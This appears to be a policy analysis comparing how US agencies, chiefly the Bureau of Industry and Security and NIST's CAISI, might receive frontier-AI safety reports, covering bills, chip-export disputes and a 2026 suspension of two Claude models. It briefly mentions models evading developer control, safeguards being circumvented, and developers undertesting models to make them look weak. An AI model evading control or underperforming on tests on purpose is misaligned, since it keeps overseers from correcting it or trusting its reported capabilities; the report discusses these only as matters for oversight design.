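In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill under which Commerce would have to ask a court to halt a dangerous model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been showing the draft to lawmakers in private, and no member had introduced it. According to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story carried by CNA that followed Politico's report, Commerce would have to show that harm was foreseeable and imminent. It would also have to show that the harm could cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

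Even then, Commerce could only ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Independent evaluators, registered with Commerce but paid by the developers, would assess each company periodically and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that developers would report critical safety incidents to the department themselves. Commerce would therefore receive a good deal of information but could do little with it on its own. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it would delay action in an emergency, and Commerce would need better evidence than if it could issue the order itself.

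Anthropic has a direct interest in that design. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access to two of its models stopped on June 12 because of export controls, which the government lifted on June 30. The draft appears to require a judge's approval before the government could cut off access this way again. Bullock, who analyzed the 2024 BIS rule, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The law firm Baker Botts's *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposal as an early private draft, one of several competing proposals.

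A Senate draft by Majority Leader John Thune, with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, has stalled over the same question of how far Commerce can go on its own authority. According to Newsquawk, which cites Punchbowl News, the senators were close to proposing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The dispute was over whether Commerce should have continuing power to seek or impose halts, or whether companies should only have to disclose their risks.

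#### Standards from NIST, and an outline

Senator Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a six-part framework on October 7, 2026. NIST would write safety standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would confirm that developers meet the standards before release. Companies would report incidents such as loss of control over AI agents. MeriTalk quotes her as saying that managing the risks takes "clear safety standards, continuous testing, and reporting of serious failures". That explains why NIST would write the standards, since that is its business, but a body that receives incident reports and pursues companies that hide them needs to work differently.

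The SAFE AI Act is at an early stage. Lau and colleagues note that Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) released an outline of it in November. Sponsors often change the lead agency between an outline and an introduced bill, so the outline is a weak guide to which agency would receive the reports.

### The proposals side by side

The table lists the seven plans in order of date, with their status in early December 2026.

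| Proposal | Date | Agency | Who heads the work | What is reported | Power to compel | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | December 2024 | Commerce | New under secretary for AI safety | Cluster locations and owners; test results; security measures; customer checks | Release bans; fines up to $1 million a day; prison for defying a ban | Died January 2025 |
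| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | September 2025 | Energy | Secretary of Energy | On request: code, data, weights, training details | No release without compliance; fines of at least $1 million a day | Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | June 2026 | Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Dangerous capabilities, breaches and incidents, within 7 days | Legal duty to report | Introduced in the House |
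| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | July 2026 | Homeland Security | Secretary, through the CISA director | Incidents, within 15 days | Subpoenas; shutdown orders; fines up to $20 million a day | House Homeland Security Committee |
| Cantwell framework | October 2026 | Commerce | NIST, for the standards | Safety and security risks; serious incidents | Audits before release | Framework without bill text |
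| Anthropic draft | October 2026 | Commerce | Commerce, with registered evaluators | Critical incidents; evaluators' warnings, within 72 hours | Suspension by a federal judge | Private draft |
| American AI Security Act | November 2026 | Commerce and the NSA | Commerce for rules, NSA for reviews | Model access; training, test and deployment information | Release generally depends on NSA recommendations | House Energy and Commerce; House Intelligence |

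### Why sponsors pick the agencies they do

Sponsors have explained at length why companies should report but have said very little about why a particular agency should get the reports. Gottheimer's remark about clearances is the clearest exception. Lieu and Moran's complaint about the export law supports giving an agency clear legal power to stop a model, but Congress could give it to Commerce as easily as to Homeland Security.

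Sponsors tend to choose the agency that matches the duty they care about most. Bills focused on classified testing name Energy or the NSA, those focused on emergency orders name CISA, and those focused on standards name NIST. Moran's two bills fit this pattern. The one that only collects information names Commerce, and the one that allows the government to shut down a system names Homeland Security. If Congress passed both, a company that lost control of a model would have to file with Commerce within seven days and with Homeland Security within 15, using different definitions of the event.

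#### Committee jurisdiction

Committee referrals explain much about the choice of agency that sponsors' stated reasons leave out. When a member introduces a bill in the House, the Speaker refers it to every committee whose subjects it touches and usually names one as primary. The Senate normally sends a bill to the one committee whose subject predominates. Most bills die in committee, so a bill has a better chance in a committee where its sponsor has a seat or allies. Sponsors can influence the referral by choosing which agency will do the work and which existing law to amend. Lieu and Moran's bill would amend the Homeland Security Act, and it went to the House Homeland Security Committee.

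Several sponsors picked agencies whose work relates to that of their own committees. Obernolte and Trahan sit on the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on commerce, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI certify private auditors. Cantwell chose NIST, which her committee oversees. A bill from Todd Young and Mark Kelly, both on the Senate Intelligence Committee, would have the NSA protect advanced AI from theft, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*.

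Sponsors may be protecting turf, but a senator who has spent years being briefed by the NSA knows what it can do and may sincerely believe it is the best choice. Both motives produce the same bill, so the pattern cannot show which one a sponsor had. It does make a sponsor's choice weak evidence that anyone compared the candidate agencies.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill shows the limits of naming an agency. It would give the whole program to the Department of Energy, but the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee because its main subject is a commercial technology. Once the program was running, the Committee on Energy and Natural Resources would oversee the department. Commerce Committee members would therefore have to spend time on a bill that gives the work and its hearings to another committee. In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who chairs a Commerce subcommittee, cosponsored the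 bill. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), this might be enough to get the bill considered, though industry would probably oppose it. Her chairmanship ends when Democrats take over the Senate in January.

A bill that divides the work between agencies can stall in more places. Either of the two House committees that received Gottheimer's bill can delay it or rewrite the half it cares about, unless the Speaker sets a deadline. This gives sponsors a reason to choose a single agency even when the duties would fit better in two.

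Bills not enacted by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and sponsors who want to continue will have to introduce new ones and choose an agency again. Lieu hopes to pass his bill before then. In January he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, as she did from 2021 to 2025. She would then decide which AI bills get a hearing there, including any that compete with her own plan for NIST.

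## The Bureau of Industry and Security

BIS has a head start on the other candidates because its staff drafted the 2024 rule and sent developers the compulsory survey that came before it. But AI reporting would be secondary to its main job of controlling exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, chemicals and AI chips. How well BIS would handle reporting depends on whether the skills it uses to police exports carry over, and on how much Commerce's political leaders would interfere.

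### How the bureau works

An American company that wants to sell a controlled product abroad may need a license. Engineers and analysts at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) study the product, the buyer and the stated use, and consult other departments. They handled about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. In fiscal 2023 the average was 38 days, and the bureau denied 2 percent of applications, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). BIS staff already judge whether to believe applicants' technical files, which is good practice for reading developers' training plans. But a large training run can be over in five weeks, so if BIS spent 62 days on each notice, it would finish its review after the model had been trained.

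BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organizations that American firms need a license to supply with controlled goods. How strictly the bureau treats listed companies depends on who is in charge. By its own count, it granted more than 2,100 licenses to supply them under President Biden and 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. The list would be of little use against an American developer that failed to file its reports.

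The bureau's special agents investigate violations and work with federal prosecutors. Its officers abroad visit buyers to check that goods are where the license says they should be. The bureau made 1,840 such checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, nearly all after shipment. Officers could use the same kind of visit to confirm that servers are in U.S. data centers, which is most of what checking a cluster report requires.

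Another office at BIS runs the compulsory section 705 surveys. In fiscal 2025 it began surveying munitions suppliers for the Defense Department and drug-ingredient makers for the Department of Health and Human Services. For each survey, BIS compels the answers and another department uses the results, an arrangement that could also suit AI reports.

The existing penalties are a poor fit for missed training reports. Export law caps civil fines at twice the value of the illegal transaction or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater. It also allows up to 20 years in prison. An unfiled training report has no transaction value, so the fixed sum would probably be the limit even if a court agreed that export law applied. The maximum fine under section 705 is lower still, so a bill that chose BIS would need its own scale of fines.

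### The declarations it already collects

#### Chemical plants

In 1997 the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons. Many chemicals that can be used to make weapons are also used to make plastics, pesticides and drugs, so the treaty requires governments to report on civilian industry. BIS set out American companies' duties under the treaty in 1999 and finalized them in *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006).

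Plants file if they make, process or use listed chemicals above set quantities, and trading companies file if they import or export them. Makers of ordinary organic chemicals also file above a certain tonnage. Most declarations are annual. Plants that handle listed chemicals must also declare their expected activity for the coming year and file again if their plans grow. A company that wants to produce the most dangerous class of chemicals above a small amount must notify BIS 200 days before it starts. This rule is a closer precedent for advance notice of a training run than anything in export licensing, though no American company currently has a declared site in that class.

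The bureau's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, written after a March 2025 call for comments that drew no replies, lists 654 declarations, reports and notices that BIS received in the year it covers. The total of 675 in the text also counts 21 inspections. About three-quarters of the submissions came from makers of ordinary organic chemicals. Three full-time employees process all the submissions, at a cost of about $424,000 a year.

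International inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague visit some of the plants to check that the declarations are accurate. Commerce leads the American team that hosts and escorts them, and federal officials can get a warrant if necessary. A visit typically lasts two days at an ordinary organic chemical plant and four or five where the chemicals are more sensitive. Each visit costs the company about $12,000 on average, and the government about twice as much.

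To protect trade secrets, Congress exempted confidential business information in the declarations from the Freedom of Information Act and set penalties for officials and inspectors who leak it. The government must tell a company before releasing any of this information. Commerce keeps the data in a closely restricted part of its network, behind a firewall, and companies can file through a secure web portal. BIS already ran the kind of portal that SIIA asked for when the bureau proposed to collect AI reports by email.

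#### Nuclear-related companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs a second reporting system under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, more information about civilian nuclear activity. Those who must report include uranium mines, makers, importers and exporters of certain nuclear equipment, and researchers whose work on the fuel cycle involves no nuclear material (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). Annual declarations are due to BIS by January 31, and the government forwards them to the IAEA in May. In its 2023 notice *Additional Protocol to the U.S. - International Atomic Energy Agency Safeguards*, the bureau counted 549 respondents and 920 total hours of work, an average of less than two hours each.

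IAEA inspectors may visit declared locations to verify the forms. They can also ask to see places the United States has not declared, but the government must agree, according to the regulations reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Complementary access*. A similar power would matter for AI because an unreported cluster is a bigger worry than a misreported one.

Both systems show that BIS can receive sensitive filings from hundreds of companies, check them for gaps and keep them confidential for years. They show much less about how well BIS can judge what the filings say. A chemical declaration takes a company about five hours, whereas BIS expected an AI developer to need 333 hours a year. The chemical and nuclear staff also pass their files to international bodies whose own experts inspect the sites. No such body exists for AI, and BIS would have to decide for itself whether a developer's answers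 were adequate.

### Staff, money and secure rooms

GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in 2024, while its funding roughly doubled. It also found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs one budget at a time. Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026. For 2027 the administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026), and House appropriators have backed an increase.

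Most of the new money would go to enforcement. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that the enforcement unit had 299 positions and needed 669, and that its officials were overburdened. A year earlier, the bureau's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) put the average load at 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. According to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told appropriators that new agents would pay for themselves in fines. Agents hired on that basis have little reason to spend a month on a late AI filing.

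The request for technical staff is far smaller, at $11.7 million for 38 engineers and other specialists, or about $308,000 each. They would assess license applications and testify in criminal cases. At that rate, the 33-person reporting office estimated earlier would cost about $10 million a year, roughly 4 percent of the bureau's 2026 budget. BIS could afford that, but hiring would be harder because it has been losing technical staff.

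Four former Commerce officials anonymously told CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months, including the main expert on chips and specialists in AI. The officials may have grievances, and 50 is their estimate, but other evidence supports their account. A federal registry lists the chief of staff post and the top deputy posts for export administration and export enforcement as vacant. Matthew Borman left in early 2025 after more than 30 years at the department. Elizabeth Cannon, who led the BIS office that polices foreign technology in American supply chains, resigned under pressure in January 2026, as Business Standard's *Trump admin pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles* reported. A BIS spokesperson said the changes would strengthen that office. Commerce did not respond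 to CBS.

Cannon's former office is also the best evidence that BIS can handle secrets. Its analysts use classified intelligence alongside companies' own documents to judge whether a foreign supplier is a threat, work that requires clearances, approved rooms and a secure network. Before a committee writes BIS into a bill, it should ask Kessler whether those rooms have space for another 30 people and how many of the bureau's engineers hold Top Secret clearances. If officials decided to classify the most valuable training methods, BIS could not keep them on the firewalled network that holds the chemical declarations.

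### Large fines, and how to read them

Kessler has called the penalties of earlier years "anemic". Total penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. BIS itself imposed $108 million of the 2025 total as civil penalties, and the rest was criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution. Most of the civil total came from Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes chip-design software, which agreed in July 2025 to pay $95 million for exports to Chinese organizations on the Entity List. The other civil penalties that year came to about $13 million, not much more than the 2024 civil total of $10 million.

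The next large case came in February 2026, when Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, agreed to pay $252 million for sales to a listed company. BIS said the penalty was the legal maximum and the second-largest it had ever imposed on its own. It was a little under 1 percent of the company's annual revenue of around $28 billion. A $36 million settlement with Bosch followed.

BIS agents also helped lead the investigation behind a March 2026 indictment of three people over $2.5 billion of servers allegedly sent to China through Southeast Asia. The servers came from Super Micro, and one of the accused co-founded the company. The case is undecided, but it shows that BIS agents will investigate a senior executive of a large American technology firm.

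Few regulators have cases as serious as these, but BIS usually treats smaller violations more leniently. In fiscal 2025 it sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative enforcement actions. An AI developer that filed a report three weeks late would most likely get a warning letter, which may be the right response to a first violation.

### The chip disputes of 2026

#### Licenses for Chinese buyers

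BIS lists its 2025 restriction of Nvidia's H20 chip among its achievements. By that July, Nvidia said the government had promised it licenses to sell the H20 to China. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* reported that the government would take a 25 percent fee. One former Commerce official told CBS that staff learned of the change from *The New York Times*.

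Licensing records released on November 19, 2026 by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican chairman show that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, according to Lau and colleagues. These included 150,000 for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If most of the chips were about as fast as the H200, they would be enough for eight or nine clusters at the threshold BIS proposed in 2024. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia later stopped H200 shipments to China.

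A president is entitled to decide what the country sells to China, and a bureau that carries out his decision is doing its job. The more awkward fact for AI reporting is that a committee chairman, during a political fight, published some of the information that companies had given Commerce in confidence. Developers would want a reporting law to say what Congress may obtain and what it may publish.

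#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore data center company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, and American officials suspect it of diverting some to China. It says it complies with the law. Commerce and the Justice Department say their investigation began in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June they inspected a Megaspeed site with Singaporean authorities. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month.

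What happened next is disputed. A Commerce official told Reuters that Nvidia contacted the investigators directly in August 2025 to ask for a meeting and told them Kessler had said it could, according to a Reuters story carried by Hindustan Times, *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*. Malay Mail's sources had said Kessler told staff that spring to limit their contact with companies. *The New York Times* reported that the case passed to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers got in touch. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and BIS says it does all enforcement "strictly by the book". Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions and get guidance.

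Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, asked Lutnick in October 2025 to investigate Megaspeed, according to Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025). Singh's *US lawmakers step up pressure on Howard Lutnick as Nvidia row deepens* recounts a later *Financial Times* report that Commerce had held back efforts to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department wanted the company listed, said publicly that the decision was Commerce's to make. BIS listed Megaspeed on November 23, 2026, 17 months after Nvidia cut it off. By then the press had reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese agent, which China denies.

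The delay seems more likely to come from a trade truce, during which the administration also put other measures against China on hold, than from a request by prosecutors. Prosecutors sometimes ask other agencies to wait so as not to alert a suspect, and the Justice Department was leading the criminal case by late 2025. But a single criminal case cannot explain why BIS added nobody to the list between October 2025 and November 2026, the first gap that long since 2008.

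#### The House inquiries

On November 19, Representatives Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, both Democrats, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had let Nvidia interfere with the investigation, and requested answers by December 1. Democrats also wrote to Lutnick's son Brandon, who chairs the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, to ask about the firm's Nvidia shares, worth about $310 million at the end of March 2026. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* notes that no inquiry has established that Nvidia improperly influenced the case or that Lutnick acted for his family's benefit. The size of the holding proves little by itself, since a financial firm can also hold a large block of shares for clients or trading.

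Republicans have demanded explanations too, and Commerce's inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips on November 20. Four days later, *The Atlantic* reported that Commerce had assigned BIS agents to Lutnick's personal security detail, three or four at a time. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), from a conservative site, reports that BIS has fewer than 200 special agents. Commerce confirmed the temporary assignments, cited serious threats against the secretary and said it had increased the number of agents. Losing four agents takes about 2 percent of that force, but it would take about 12 percent of a 33-person AI reporting office.

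#### The draft chip rule

In May 2025 Commerce dropped the Biden administration's framework for AI chip exports and promised a simpler one. A draft went to other agencies in late February 2026. Under it, foreign governments might have had to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees before importing 200,000 chips or more. Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving a reason, Freifeld reported for Reuters. A former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreements within the administration. A week earlier, Commerce had said that any new rules would not resemble Biden's, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

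Administrations often withdraw drafts, and withdrawing this one may have been justified, but chip exporters went almost a year without the promised replacement. AI developers could face a similar wait if BIS had to update a threshold by regulation. A law would reduce that risk if it let the threshold adjust by formula or set a deadline for the bureau to review it.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 12, 2026, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied in the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. BIS can use this kind of letter to require one company to get a license for a particular export, even if the published rules do not. The letter takes effect without public comment or a judge's approval. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department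 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of such a letter on AI models unprecedented.

Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An AI service does not normally know its users' nationalities, so shutting off access for everyone was the quickest safe way to comply. The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026) reports that the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Lutnick gave no details in the letter. Commerce later allowed release to some trusted partners. On June 30, Lutnick lifted the requirement entirely in a second letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

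Ten days before the first letter, Trump had signed the executive order that disclaims any mandatory licensing of frontier models. Commerce relied on export law instead, so it did not formally contradict him. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog gives reasons to doubt that export law reaches that far. Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, while customers receive only their output, and BIS has previously said that potential access alone to controlled technology does not count as releasing it. The essay suggests that Commerce could in principle have put the models on its published control list.

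The episode is good evidence that Commerce can move fast. One signature stopped two of the most advanced models in the world, and any agency that might face a dangerous system will want a similar power. The episode is also evidence of how much discretion the secretary has. He imposed the requirement, decided who was exempt and removed it, all without publishing the technical findings. Anthropic said afterwards that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

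If a developer must tell BIS about a flaw in its own safeguards, the officials who read the report work for the secretary who can shut the model down that afternoon. The developer's lawyers will remember what happened in June and advise it to write the vaguest report the law permits. The opposing argument is that an informed agency would not need to act so crudely, since it could ask the developer about the flaw before sending a letter. Both are probably true, and which effect is stronger would depend on whether the law limits how the government may use what companies report.

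### How BIS measures up

BIS has more expertise in chips than in AI models. With some hiring, its engineers and overseas officers could run a register of clusters and catch owners who underreport. It would need CAISI or another body to handle test results, since its 2025 annual report describes no testing of AI models. The clearest sign of trouble would be technical posts still vacant a year after Congress funds them. Another would be BIS asking every developer the same follow-up questions because its staff don't know what else to ask.

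The bureau has some of what it would need to protect secrets. Its chemical program has kept trade secrets under a strong statute, and its supply-chain office already works with intelligence. But that office has lost its director, and classified AI filings would be far more valuable to spies than chemical tonnages. If an auditor found AI reports on Commerce's general network, or found that too many people had permission to open them, there would still be time to fix the problem.

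The enforcement culture is the best reason to choose BIS. Its staff have taken on large American firms, won substantial penalties, and made a habit of inspecting in person. It is less certain that they would do the same with a leading AI developer. Sending the same company warning letters quarter after quarter, or going a year without visiting an American data center, would be signs that they would not.

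BIS does badly on political exposure. Its decisions go up to an under secretary whom former staff accuse of insisting on approving the smallest matters, and then to a secretary whose department also promotes American AI abroad. Between July 2025 and November 2026, the administration reversed the bureau's position on a major chip, additions to the Entity List stopped for 13 months, and a company involved in an investigation contacted the investigators directly and, according to a Commerce official, told them their boss had said it could. None of this proves corruption, and a different secretary might run things quite differently, but a reporting law has to work under bad secretaries too. Congress could require BIS to log every contact between a reporting company and the department's political appointees, and to send the log to the inspector general. If deadlines slipped for one developer but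 not its competitors, or a file moved to another department soon after a call from the company's lawyers, the inspector general could use the log to see who had asked for the change.

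## NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the work that BIS would find hardest. Its staff test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before their public release. But developers give it access voluntarily, and the center is part of NIST, whose standards are also voluntary. To run a reporting regime, CAISI would need legal powers it has never had, more money and steadier leadership.

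### What the center does

The Biden administration created the center as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" body. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

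The center gets access to American models through voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. Meta was not among the five. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that the center had already renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

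According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the May agreements allow testing before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions are useful because ordinary ones refuse dangerous requests, which keeps testers from seeing what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. This work concerns models, so handling notices of training runs and keeping a register of clusters would be new to the center.

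According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, which uses the center's newest name, CAISI is in charge of unclassified evaluations, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It coordinates with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on further tests. Because the NSA chooses the models for the classified framework, CAISI contributes to the classified work without running it.

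The center also has duties that regulators do not normally have, such as representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for CAISI: the spread of AI through the economy, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. The list did not include checking what American developers tell the government.

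### A test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 the center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Anyone can download the model's weights, so the center did not need the company's cooperation. It used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in five fields, and ran two OpenAI models and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for comparison. The center had built one of the benchmarks, PortBench, and another, ARC-AGI-2, used unpublished puzzles. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on six of the nine benchmarks.

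| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Combined rating, all nine | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

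The center added a qualifying note to DeepSeek's hacking score. It combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each problem's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. It reported the results as Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. If the center kept the usual chess scale, the 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given problem were about 14 times DeepSeek's. The margins of error were under 30 points for all three models in the table, so chance does not explain the gaps.

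The center concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about eight months behind the leading American ones, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported. DeepSeek had rated its model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but Digital Today reported that CAISI measured it at the level of the older GPT-5.

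On the well-known public tests in the table, DeepSeek came within five points of Opus 4.6 or beat it. It trailed by more on PortBench, the unpublished puzzles and hacking. Models may learn public test problems during training, by accident or design, or the public tests may have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. Either way, a reader who had only the company's figures would have overrated the model.

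DeepSeek had a reason to make its model look strong, but a reporting agency would often have to check claims from developers with the opposite incentive. An American developer reporting on its model's ability to help with biological weapons would have a reason to make the model look weak, and the easiest way to do that is to put little effort into the test. To catch this, testers have to repeat the test with more effort than the developer made, on a version of the model without safeguards. The DeepSeek exercise shows that the center can run careful comparisons, but it is weaker evidence that the center's staff could expose a developer that had undertested its own model.

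The center's recent published assessments mostly concern Chinese systems. An earlier one, of the model Kimi K2 Thinking, included what CAISI calls a "CCP alignment score", which measures how closely a model follows the Chinese Communist Party's line. Another covered GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). NIST does list newer guidance from the center on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. Reports filed under a new law would mostly be confidential, but outsiders can only judge whether the testers are competent if the center publishes some of its methods and results.

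### Staff, money and computing

The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, the Associated Press reported in November 2026. At the $308,000 that BIS budgets for each new technical specialist, $10 million would pay for 32 people if the center spent nothing on anything else.

Testing also needs computing power, which the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, estimates would cost a serious evaluation program millions of dollars a year. If the center spent $3 million on computing, the remaining money would pay for about 23 people. NIST's page on the center gives no figures for staff, security clearances or chips. Before assigning the reports to the center, a committee should ask for all three figures and for the number of the center's analysts who have ready access to a classified network.

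The 33-person reporting office estimated earlier would cost about as much as all of CAISI does now. Of that office's 21,800 hours of variable work, 9,600 would go to reading developers' answers to technical questions, which CAISI's testers are well suited to do. Another 7,000 would go to site inspections and checks against outside evidence, in which the testers have no particular experience.

The center is beginning to get tests from outside. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, published it on October 28. Such partnerships let the center do more with a small budget. They also bring conflicts of interest, since Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025 and would have to report under almost any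 federal reporting law.

#### The proposed national laboratory

More money alone would not solve the hiring problem. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the maximum that nearly all government employees can earn, and senior researchers receive at least five times that maximum, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. The paper proposes that Commerce sponsor a federally funded research and development center, which is a laboratory that an outside organization runs under a long-term government contract, such as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, managed by Caltech. Such a laboratory can pay more than a federal agency and hire faster.

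The proposal describes a prototype and a full-size laboratory. The prototype would have dozens of staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the scale of the full version, the federation cites the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of around $130 million. The laboratory would develop ways to measure AI models, test them for security problems and advise on export controls. CAISI would oversee it and exchange staff with it.

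Recent laboratories of this type have taken about 18 months to set up, so one that Commerce announced in January 2027 would open around July 2028. Federal rules require the sponsor to have enough in-house expertise to judge the laboratory's work, so a weakened CAISI would make the proposal harder to carry out. The laboratory could test models and help read technical filings, but only federal officials could decide to investigate or fine a company. The laboratory would also give another group of people access to developers' secrets.

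### Whether testers should also regulate

The main argument against CAISI is that NIST has almost no history of compelling or punishing anyone. Companies follow its standards because they are useful, or because a customer or another regulator insists on them. NIST does have one small power to compel, since its teams that investigate building collapses have been able to issue subpoenas since 2002. But their investigations end in recommendations, and state and local governments decide whether to change their building codes. A NIST official who found that a developer had lied in a filing would have no colleagues who had ever built a case against a company.

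Developers also cooperate with the center partly because it cannot penalize them. Five of them signed agreements voluntarily, and the terms let them lend models without safeguards, which a company would hesitate to show a body that could fine it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to the Associated Press. It may want a competent government tester, but a company would also naturally prefer a tester without enforcement powers. If CAISI became the enforcer, developers' lawyers would probably join conversations that now take place between engineers, and the testers would learn less.

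How much this matters depends on how reliably developers cooperate. A developer can leave a voluntary agreement, and is most likely to do so when it has something to hide. A legal duty would cover those cases and any developer that never signed, but it could not easily compel extra help, such as having engineers explain why a model behaved oddly in a test.

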